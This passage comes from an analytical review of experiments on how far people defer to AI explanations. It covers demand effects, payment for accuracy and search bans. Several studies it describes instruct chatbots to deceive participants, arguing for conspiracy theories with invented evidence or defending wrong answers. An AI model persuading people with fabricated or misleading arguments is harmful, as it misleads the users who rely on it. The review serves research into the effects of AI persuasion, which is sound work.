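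The gap between the "more" and "less" groups shows how far an explicit request can move behaviour. With the milder wording, the gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations, ranged from about zero to 0.29, and in most tasks did not differ significantly from zero. With the stronger wording, it averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. If the hints that participants pick up in an ordinary experiment are weaker than an explicit statement, their natural behaviour should lie between the two groups.

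That inference is valid only if people comply with requests more than they defy them. To check, de Quidt and colleagues had some participants do the same task twice, adding the stronger request the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

The method can also test whether a finding would hold despite a demand effect. In the key-pressing task, participants worked harder when they earned a cent per hundred points than when they earned nothing extra. To find the smallest possible effect of pay, de Quidt and colleagues compared paid participants asked to do less with unpaid ones asked to do more. To find the largest, they reversed the requests. The effect of pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the milder wording and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the stronger, so pay increased effort even at the lowest estimate.

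As a rough illustration, if ratings on the headline experiment's five-point slider had a standard deviation of 1.2, the milder request would shift them by about 0.16 points and the stronger one by about 0.72. A wrong verdict without an explanation left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher than a correct one did. A vague sense of what the researchers expected could explain only a small part of that difference, but something as forceful as a direct request for a favour could explain all of it. The extra effect of a deceptive explanation on those headlines was less than half as large, so a vague sense of the researchers' expectations could explain more of it. But both groups received the same invitation to revise, so the explanation itself would have had to create the additional demand.

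Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants confirm a hypothesis when researchers reveal it. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. The experiments covered the framing of an article about free speech, the choice of news stories, a job applicant's name on a résumé, attitudes to a hypothetical country that was or wasn't a democracy, and views of a welfare recipient (*Online Appendix for "Demand Effects in Survey Experiments"*). According to de Quidt and colleagues, some participants in the résumé experiment read that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to do better, while others read the opposite prediction, each with a reason.

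Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants the researchers' intent did not alter the treatment effects. Even paying participants to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect. They conclude that participants have a limited ability to adjust their behaviour to match researchers' expectations.

The two results are compatible because the requests differed in difficulty. Anyone can give more money or press keys faster. To confirm a prediction about a difference between two groups, a participant has to work out which group they are in and which answer would help. Moving a slider towards an AI's verdict is more like giving more money, so the figures from de Quidt and colleagues better indicate how much people defer. Mummolo and Peterson's finding is more relevant to the difference between the effects of deceptive and honest explanations, which participants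 would find hard to produce on purpose.

Mummolo and Peterson's result may have a less reassuring explanation. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests that people may have ignored the information about the researchers' intent because they weren't reading carefully. If so, demand effects could be larger among careful readers, the people that researchers on AI explanations try to recruit.

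Asking for the same rating before and after a message might also create demand, since it draws attention to the change. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes this conclusion for resting on just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson write in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that experimental economists generally think good design is normally enough to deal with demand.

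None of these tests involved AI explanations, and Danry and colleagues did not include such a test in the headline experiment, though it would be simple to add. Researchers could tell a third of participants that they expect people to move towards the AI's verdicts, tell another third that they expect people to move away, and tell the rest nothing. They could then compare the effects of deceptive and honest explanations within each group. This would measure compliance but not borrowed trust. To measure borrowed trust, researchers would have to vary who appears to have supplied the AI, such as a university or an unknown website, while keeping its messages the same.

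### An AI that argued for conspiracy theories

Four studies in which participants had little reason to see the AI as a vetted fact-checker provide a good comparison with the headline experiment. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 American adults discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had warned them on the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, but had not told them that the AI had instructions to take a side. In the headline experiment, participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive, and the researchers then described the task as collaborating with an AI.

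Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated the theory again after the conversation. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so most arguments for them count as deceptive explanations and most arguments against them as honest ones. In the first, second and fourth studies, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side.

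| | Participants | Change when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3: standard GPT-4o instructed to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
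| Study 4: Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it had instructions to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

Large shifts therefore occurred even though participants were warned about accuracy and the AI had no fact-checking role. This counts against the idea that people accept deceptive explanations only when a researcher seems to vouch for them. But Costello and colleagues could still have influenced participants, because they supplied the AI and built it into their survey.

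These studies also compare deceptive and honest explanations more cleanly than the headline experiment does. In Study 1, belief averaged 55 before the conversation, which left similar room to move in both directions. Neither of the first two studies found a significant difference in average movement between deceptive and honest explanations. The distributions differed in Study 1, where 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory and 7% when it argued for it. People who started undecided did not show the advantage for deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues found.

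In Study 3, Costello and colleagues withdrew the AI's permission to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". A fact-checking program rated 5.9% of the AI's claims in support of the theories as false, down from 22.8% in Study 2. Arguments for the theories increased belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

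Part of this fall came from the AI arguing against the theory it was told to promote. It did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it had been instructed to, and belief dropped by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. In the rest, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect by selecting true statements that suggested a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the AI's refusals, but their figures imply a more even split, with roughly four of the seven points coming from weaker persuasion and three from conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory.

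Study 3 also provides indirect evidence about authority. The researchers changed what the AI could say but kept the procedure for participants the same. If participants had simply followed whatever an AI in a study told them, truthful arguments for a conspiracy theory should have worked nearly as well as invented ones. They were about a third weaker, so the content of the arguments mattered too. However, the samples were recruited separately, and the average participant was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. The steady effect of honest arguments makes this age gap a less likely explanation for the difference. Costello and colleagues treat all Study 3 results as exploratory.

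Costello and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that demand produced their results. One is Mummolo and Peterson's general finding, which did not involve chatbots or requests to reconsider a personal belief. The other comes from Study 4, where participants also wrote mock social media posts about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After it argued for a theory, that share rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. They reason that demand should have affected beliefs and posts equally.

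That reasoning is questionable. Some participants may be willing to please a researcher by moving a slider but reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory in a post, even if the post is hypothetical. Compliance would then change their ratings but not their posts. Sincere belief combined with concern for their reputation would have the same effect, so researchers can't tell from the posts which explanation is correct.

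Demand effects are a more serious concern for the third rating. After the AI had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false or fabricated information and had them confirm that they had probably seen false claims. Participants then talked to a second AI, which rebutted those claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The rebuttals may well have worked, but by then it was clear to participants which answer the researchers considered correct.

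Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users moved less. These correlations offer little support for the idea that regular use outside the laboratory makes people more deferential, though frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

### When people know the AI wants to persuade them

After the conversations in Study 1, participants rated how biased the AI had seemed on a scale from −2 (unbiased) to 2 (biased). The AI that promoted conspiracy theories scored 0.14 and the one that argued against them scored 0.19, a difference that was not significant. In both cases the AI was trying to persuade participants, but the researchers had not told them so. An assistant role may matter mostly because it keeps people from asking whether the AI favors a side.

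*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined how people react when they do know. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran the same preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or persuade. In the informational version, the campaigner or chatbot shared information, answered questions and let participants decide what to do with the information. In the persuasive version, the campaigner or chatbot tried to change participants' opinions, using persuasion techniques and adapting the arguments to what participants said.

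The table shows the average effect of each change on seven-point scales.

| | Persuasive instead of informational, US | Same, UK | AI instead of human, US | Same, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
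| Intention to avoid campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Only one of the four effects on willingness to take part was statistically significant, the British drop for persuasive contact. All the effects on other outcomes were significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that people would find persuasion especially objectionable when it came from an AI. They found no such interaction in the United States, and on four outcomes in the United Kingdom the combined effect of AI and persuasion was less negative than the two separate effects added together.

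The largest figures need some caution because one of the three statements used to measure the threat to freedom was "The outreach tried to pressure me". People who had just read about a campaigner using persuasion techniques could agree with it because they had understood the description. The persuasive version also disclosed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a short label such as "this chatbot supports the campaign".

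More importantly, nobody in this experiment talked to an AI or changed a belief. Participants thought worse of a contact whose aim was to persuade them, and of the organisation behind it, but this does not show that they would resist its arguments. The small effects on willingness to take part suggest that many would still have the conversation. An AI introduced as an assistant plausibly meets less resistance than one introduced as a persuader, but to establish this, researchers would need to have both give the same deceptive explanations and measure how much people defer to each.

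If the role does matter in that way, its importance depends on the setting. The laboratory role is realistic for people who get an accidental error from a general-purpose chatbot and for targets of a campaign that hides its purpose, because both groups think of the chatbot as an assistant. Where the law or a platform's rules require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is trying to persuade people, results from experiments with a supposedly neutral assistant could overstate how readily people defer to the chatbot.

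## Pay for accuracy

Participants in the headline experiment earned the same hourly rate however accurately they judged the headlines, so they had no financial reason to work out whether an explanation was true. People may therefore defer less to an AI when they lose something by answering wrongly. Researchers have tested this by tying pay to accuracy, though most of the sums have been small.

### Four ways to pay a participant

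Flat pay is a fixed sum for finishing the study. The simplest accuracy incentive adds a bonus for each correct answer. If there is only a bonus, a guess never earns less than a blank, so participants have no financial reason to admit they don't know. A penalty for errors gives them one. If a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering raises expected pay only for someone who is more than 50% sure. Researchers can also reward independent judgement by paying extra when a participant gets the answer right without accepting the AI's advice. Participants can earn that reward by ignoring good advice or pretending to ignore it.

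*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI. Researchers described what they paid workers in 88 of these studies, of which 47 combined base pay with a bonus and five offered only a bonus. The paper reports 41 studies with base pay alone, but its other totals imply 36. Flat pay is therefore common in this field, though more than half of the studies offered a bonus.

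The bonuses varied widely. In one study, participants could earn up to a dollar for accurate forecasts on top of a dollar for taking part. In another, only the two people who made the most virtual money received a bonus, so anyone who fell behind had little reason to keep trying. Researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb and did not explain the amount, although a few cited the minimum wage or a platform's recommendation. Kaur and colleagues worry that the money can replace the stakes of the decision as a participant's main motive. Someone who plays a doctor in an online study has no patient to harm, so any reason to be careful has to come from the payment scheme.

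### What a minute of checking costs

One study in the review paid $12 an hour, which is 20 cents a minute. Suppose that a participant at this wage can earn a 20-cent bonus for a correct answer, and that checking the AI's answer takes a minute. The minute costs 20 cents, because the participant could have spent it on other paid work. What the check brings in is

expected gain = bonus × (chance of being right after checking − chance of being right without checking)

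The table applies this to a participant who would otherwise accept the AI's answer.

| Chance that the AI is right | Chance of being right after checking | Expected gain | Checking time it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10 cents | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 75% | 5 cents | 15 seconds |
| 80% | 100% | 4 cents | 12 seconds |
| 95% | 100% | 1 cent | 3 seconds |

A minute of checking loses the participant 10 cents even if the AI is wrong half the time and checking always reveals the right answer. The bonus would cover a full minute only if the AI were certain to be wrong and the check certain to succeed. Which row applies depends on the participant's own estimate of the AI's accuracy. Someone who takes the AI for a tested product may estimate 95% and so see almost nothing to gain from checking, even in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time.

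Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a general version of this rule. Let P<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI is right and P<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person is right after solving the problem alone. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. Accepting the AI's answer brings an expected γP<sub>AI</sub> − β(1 − P<sub>AI</sub>). Solving the problem brings γP<sub>H</sub> − β(1 − P<sub>H</sub>) − λ. Someone who cares only about earnings accepts the AI's answer whenever

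P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is how far the AI's accuracy can fall below the person's before it becomes worthwhile for the person to solve the problem. With 20 cents of effort and a 20-cent reward, it equals 1, so accepting the AI's answer is always at least as profitable as solving the problem. With a $20 reward, it falls to 0.01, and an improvement of one percentage point would justify spending the minute. A bonus and a penalty have the same effect on someone who has to give an answer, because the formula depends only on their sum, but their effects differ when "I don't know" is allowed.

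Real participants don't calculate like this. Some dislike being wrong, and some have no better-paid task waiting. A small bonus may also signal that the researcher cares about accuracy. The arithmetic shows only that when a 20-cent bonus fails to improve accuracy, the result is weak evidence about what people would do with more at stake.

### Motive and means

Deferring to the AI can therefore be a reasonable way to save effort when pay is flat. A participant who does this might be far more careful when a chatbot tells her that two medicines are safe to take together. If so, experiments with flat pay overstate how much people defer on questions where a mistake could do serious harm. They could still represent casual questions fairly well, because someone who asks about a headline out of curiosity also loses little by being wrong.

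This argument assumes that people would notice the error if they tried harder, but effort helps only those able to detect it. A participant can work through a logic puzzle again, but someone without a search engine can't determine whether Planned Parenthood announced an event for April 2 by thinking longer. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which performance-based pay raised quality only on tasks where extra effort improves the result.

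Large payments may do little to improve accuracy, even on problems that people could in principle solve. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong, including puzzles from the cognitive reflection test. The study did not involve AI. The students were offered no bonus, a standard laboratory bonus, or one about a hundred times as large, which was more than a month's income. The largest bonus increased the time they spent by about 40% but improved their performance only slightly or not at all, so they evidently tried harder without finding a better method.

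When an AI is available, participants paid for accuracy can put effort into deciding whether to ask for its advice and whether to reject it, as well as into the task itself. This makes it hard to use studies without an AI to predict how pay affects deference.

### Puzzles that people can work out

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles adapted from the cognitive reflection test. Participants could consult a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked or not at all. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale that was deceptive when the answer was wrong.

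In their first experiment, 359 people took part at a university laboratory with no incentive for accuracy. Those with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 31.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, so its errors lowered accuracy by about 14 points. That average includes people who never asked for its answer, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

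The third experiment added bonuses for accuracy. Of 450 participants from Prolific, 238 received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other 212 received no bonuses or feedback. Everyone could use the chatbot on all puzzles except one, which was placed at random and served as a baseline.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
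|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accepted the chatbot's right answer | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot. Rejection of its wrong answers more than doubled, but participants still accepted most of them.

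The experiment cannot show how much of this change came from money, because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback. Someone who copied the chatbot's answer and immediately learned that it was wrong had good reason to distrust the next one, with or without a bonus. The lottery probably added little, because if there was a single $20 prize, each of the paid group's roughly 1,050 correct answers earned an entry worth about two cents. Comparing the two groups on the first puzzle alone would come closer to isolating the incentive, since no one had received feedback yet, although participants may also work harder when they expect feedback.

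The bonus and feedback seem to have made people solve more of the puzzles themselves, which let them recognize wrong answers. One would expect this on problems that people can work out with more effort. With the bonus and feedback, people did almost 22 points better on the puzzle when they had no chatbot. General distrust of the chatbot can't explain the whole pattern, because it would have made people reject right answers more often too, and they accepted them slightly more often.

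### Facts that people know or don't know

Effort should help less with questions that depend on memory. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in written descriptions and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first two of five experiments, which offered no incentive for accuracy, access to the AI reduced the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in the first and from 44% to 3% in the second.

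In the other three experiments (Studies 2 to 4), the researchers randomly assigned some participants to earn 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and receive nothing for "I don't know". Participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

| | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
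|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Everyone received a small base payment, so "paid" here means paid for accuracy. The accuracy incentive increased "I don't know" responses only in Study 3, possibly because it was mentioned with every question there but only once, at the start, in Study 2. Participants in Study 2 also reported how confident they were in each answer, which may have encouraged guessing.

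The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines figures from different experiments. It reports that "I don't know" answers rose from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%, compared with 44% and 27% without AI. The 3% and 44% come from an experiment in which nobody was paid for accuracy, while the 8% and 16% come from Study 3. Within Study 3, the incentive raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and accuracy from 11% to 16% among people with the AI. Those paid participants should be compared with paid participants who had no AI, who answered "I don't know" 41% of the time and correctly 27% of the time.

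With the AI, the incentive raised accuracy in Studies 2, 3 and 4. Without the AI, it raised accuracy in Study 2 but had no effect in Studies 3 and 4, as it could not give people knowledge they lacked. Participants with an incentive asked for advice less often (in Study 3, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentive). In Study 4 they could not avoid the advice, yet the incentive still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some of them must have rejected the AI's answer after seeing it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, but widespread searching seems unlikely because it should also have helped the paid participants who had no AI.

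These results suggest that people don't defer to the AI only because checking isn't worth the time. Paid participants could protect their money without checking anything by typing "I don't know". In Study 3, those with the AI got 16% of questions right and about 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of roughly 36 cents over six questions under the payment rule. Paid participants without the AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

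False confidence is a better explanation. In Study 2, paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it. Someone who is 73.5% sure would expect to gain nearly 5 cents by answering. A penalty can only discourage people from giving answers they suspect are wrong. Money doesn't fully explain the choices of participants without the AI either, since they declined only 21% of the questions despite being less than 40% confident on average. They may have enjoyed guessing, or 10 cents may have been too little to matter to them. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether larger stakes, or a risk to one's reputation, would have a stronger effect.

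### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward for independence would reduce deference. They asked 180 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one, an AI suggested a category and displayed its confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or classify the image themselves on a separate screen, where the suggestion did not appear. They had five minutes for 30 images, so time spent on one image left less for the others.

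Three payment schemes each offered up to £1.80 on top of a £1 base payment. The first paid 6 pence for every correct answer. The second paid 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if the participant had solved the image independently. The third paid 3 pence for a correct answer and a 6-pence bonus for solving an image independently if the AI's confidence on that image was low.

| | Correct answers only | Bonus on every image | Bonus on selected images |
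|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Acceptance of the AI's suggestions fell from 50.5% to 13.0%, but this greatly exaggerates how much less participants relied on the AI. Many chose to solve an image and then entered the answer that the AI had just suggested. Some of them no doubt recognized the object for themselves, but some explained that they did this to collect the bonus. If the percentages in the second row refer to all images, participants gave the AI's answer on about 68% of images under the first scheme, 58% under the second and 52% under the third.

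Accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report both small differences as highly significant, which is hard to accept because the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an effect that small would ordinarily be far from significant. The reported significance probably comes from how they weighted participants. The fall in acceptance is large enough that this objection doesn't undermine it.

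The selective bonus looked most promising on images that people generally classified better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, though this gain is also uncertain in a sample of this size. The scheme depends on knowing in advance where the AI is likely to fail, which the researchers could predict reliably from its confidence scores. Someone who sets up a chatbot to deceive would presumably make it sound confident, so an employer or platform could not use its stated confidence to decide where to offer the bonus.

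### Paid quiz takers and a persuasive AI

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied people using an AI that argued for its answers, which was not part of the tests with film questions or photographs. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either a human or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

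Paid quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when human persuaders did. As with the puzzles, some people would have made these mistakes anyway, since those who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 55.1%, a drop of about 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and told them that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Participants had little means of checking that input, because the researchers banned web searches and AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them. The experiment shows that deceptive explanations can mislead people who are paid to be accurate. It had no group without accuracy pay, so it cannot show whether the pay made people harder to mislead.

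The share of quiz takers who followed Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or roughly 14 points between the first question and the last. The share who followed its arguments for right answers did not fall significantly. A follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI's arguments after noticing an error. The incentive may have made them more watchful, but so may seeing the AI argue for something they knew was false.

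### Deceptive against honest explanations

In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was almost never right, so they measure only how people respond to wrong answers. In the photograph experiment by Holstein and colleagues, the AI was often right, and the bonuses reduced acceptance of good advice too. On images that the AI classified better than people did, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the bonus on every image and to 52.3% with the selective bonus. But the AI gave category labels without reasons, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of explanations. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Liu and colleagues, the same AI argued for right and wrong answers, so their results can be used to compare deceptive explanations with honest ones.

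In the puzzle experiment, that difference seems to depend heavily on pay and feedback. Without them, participants who consulted the chatbot adopted 80.0% of its wrong answers and 87.6% of its right ones, an advantage of about 8 points for honest explanations. With them, the figures were 57.7% and 92.2%, an advantage of about 35 points, although average adoption fell by only 9 points.

However, adoption is a misleading measure here, because a person who solves a puzzle alone will agree with an honest explanation and disagree with a deceptive one without being influenced by either. It is better to compare accuracy with the AI to accuracy without it. As with the headline ratings, the last two columns of the table show each effect as a share of the largest possible change, here a rise to 100% or a fall to zero.

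| | Accuracy without AI | Effect of honest AI | Effect of deceptive AI | Honest, share of distance | Deceptive, share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | +26.1 points | −11.7 points | 45% | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | +16.8 points | −18.7 points | 47% | 29% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude, bonus | 70.2% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | 41% | 22% |
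| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek, bonus | 75.3% | +8.3 points | −17.5 points | 34% | 23% |

Measured in points, the bonus and feedback appear to have turned an advantage for honest explanations into a slight advantage for deceptive ones, but the effects barely changed as shares of the available distance. The simplest interpretation is that participants got better at the puzzles while the chatbot influenced them about as much as before, in both directions. The baseline comes from one puzzle per person, so the close match between the two rows could be partly luck.

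An incentive can raise people's unaided accuracy, which leaves less room for honest explanations to raise it further and more room for deceptive ones to lower it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their quiz takers' high accuracy may have had this effect. Deceptive explanations can then look more powerful in a paid experiment than in an unpaid one, even if pay doesn't change how people respond to them. In all four rows, honest explanations closed a larger share of the distance than deceptive ones did. The result was similar for Danry and colleagues' false headlines, but not for their true ones.

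To measure how pay changes the difference in effect between deceptive and honest explanations, researchers would have to randomize pay separately from feedback, use both kinds of explanation, and include a group without an AI at each level of pay. They would also have to decide whether participants may look things up. Liu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers but forbade them to look things up. People rarely face that combination when they ask a chatbot a question that matters to them.

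## Looking things up

Someone at home who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up, but participants in experiments often can't, or don't know whether they're allowed to. How much this difference matters depends on whether people may consult other sources, whether they do, and whether what they find leads them to the truth. Even when a study allows searching, hardly anyone may do it, and people who search carefully can end up more convinced of a falsehood.

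### The case for barring search

Some researchers want participants who can follow an AI's explanation but can't check its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, argue that people who can verify an answer, from their own knowledge or with outside tools, don't depend on the explanation and may ignore it. An experiment on such people would find little difference between kinds of explanation, however persuasive each might be to someone who did depend on it.

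Palod and colleagues looked for such people among high school graduates on Prolific. The researchers took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

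The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the working it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace. Another model wrote the one-sided explanations, with instructions to defend the answer whether or not it was correct, so they were deceptive for wrong answers and honest for right ones.

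Participants also rated how well they knew each problem, and those ratings partly support the argument. In the group without explanations, people who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. With one-sided explanations, the figures were 76.9% and 51.2%. Knowledge mattered far more than the explanation, as Palod and colleagues would expect. But the explanation also made little difference to accuracy among people without that knowledge, and these subgroups are small.

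The argument is a good reason to bar search when the aim is to learn how explanations affect people who depend on them. It gives little support for applying the result to people who could check, because understanding ordinary use also requires knowing how many people depend on the explanation. An explanation can also help readers by giving them details to check, which a bare verdict of "true" does not, and barring search removes that benefit. For example, the deceptive explanation of the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline described a bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, which a sceptical reader could have searched for.

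### More acceptance, less false trust

Palod and colleagues measured how often participants accepted the AI's answers as correct. They also measured false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Accepted overall | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% |
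| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% |

The one-sided explanation raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, yet false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. To see how both can happen, let *a* be the share of wrong answers that people accept and *b* the share of right ones. When the AI gives equal numbers of each,

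overall acceptance = (*a* + *b*) / 2

false trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, participants without an explanation accepted about 27 wrong answers and 30 right ones. With a one-sided explanation, they accepted 29 wrong and 37 right. They accepted more wrong answers, but these made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted. False trust can therefore fall even when more people believe false answers.

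False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. With a one-sided explanation, it was near 44% mostly because the AI was designed to be wrong half the time. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would have been about 4%.

In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust was highest without any explanation, although their introduction says that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust". They attribute the higher false trust without explanations to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it means the explanations helped somewhat. The abstract's claim that these explanations increase acceptance regardless of correctness also fits the figures poorly. One-sided explanations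 increased acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones, while reasoning traces left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

The samples are too small to settle any of this. The percentages for wrong answers match 52 acceptances out of 96 without an explanation and 58 out of 100 with a one-sided one, which suggests that one group had 24 people instead of 25. If every judgement were independent, this 3.8-point difference would be about half its standard error, and the 13.6-point increase for right answers would be about twice its standard error. But the eight judgements from each person are not independent. The main text gives no significance tests. Palod and colleagues present the advantage of seeing both sides as their most hopeful finding, but it amounts to seven fewer wrong answers accepted out of 96.

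### Whether participants obey the rule

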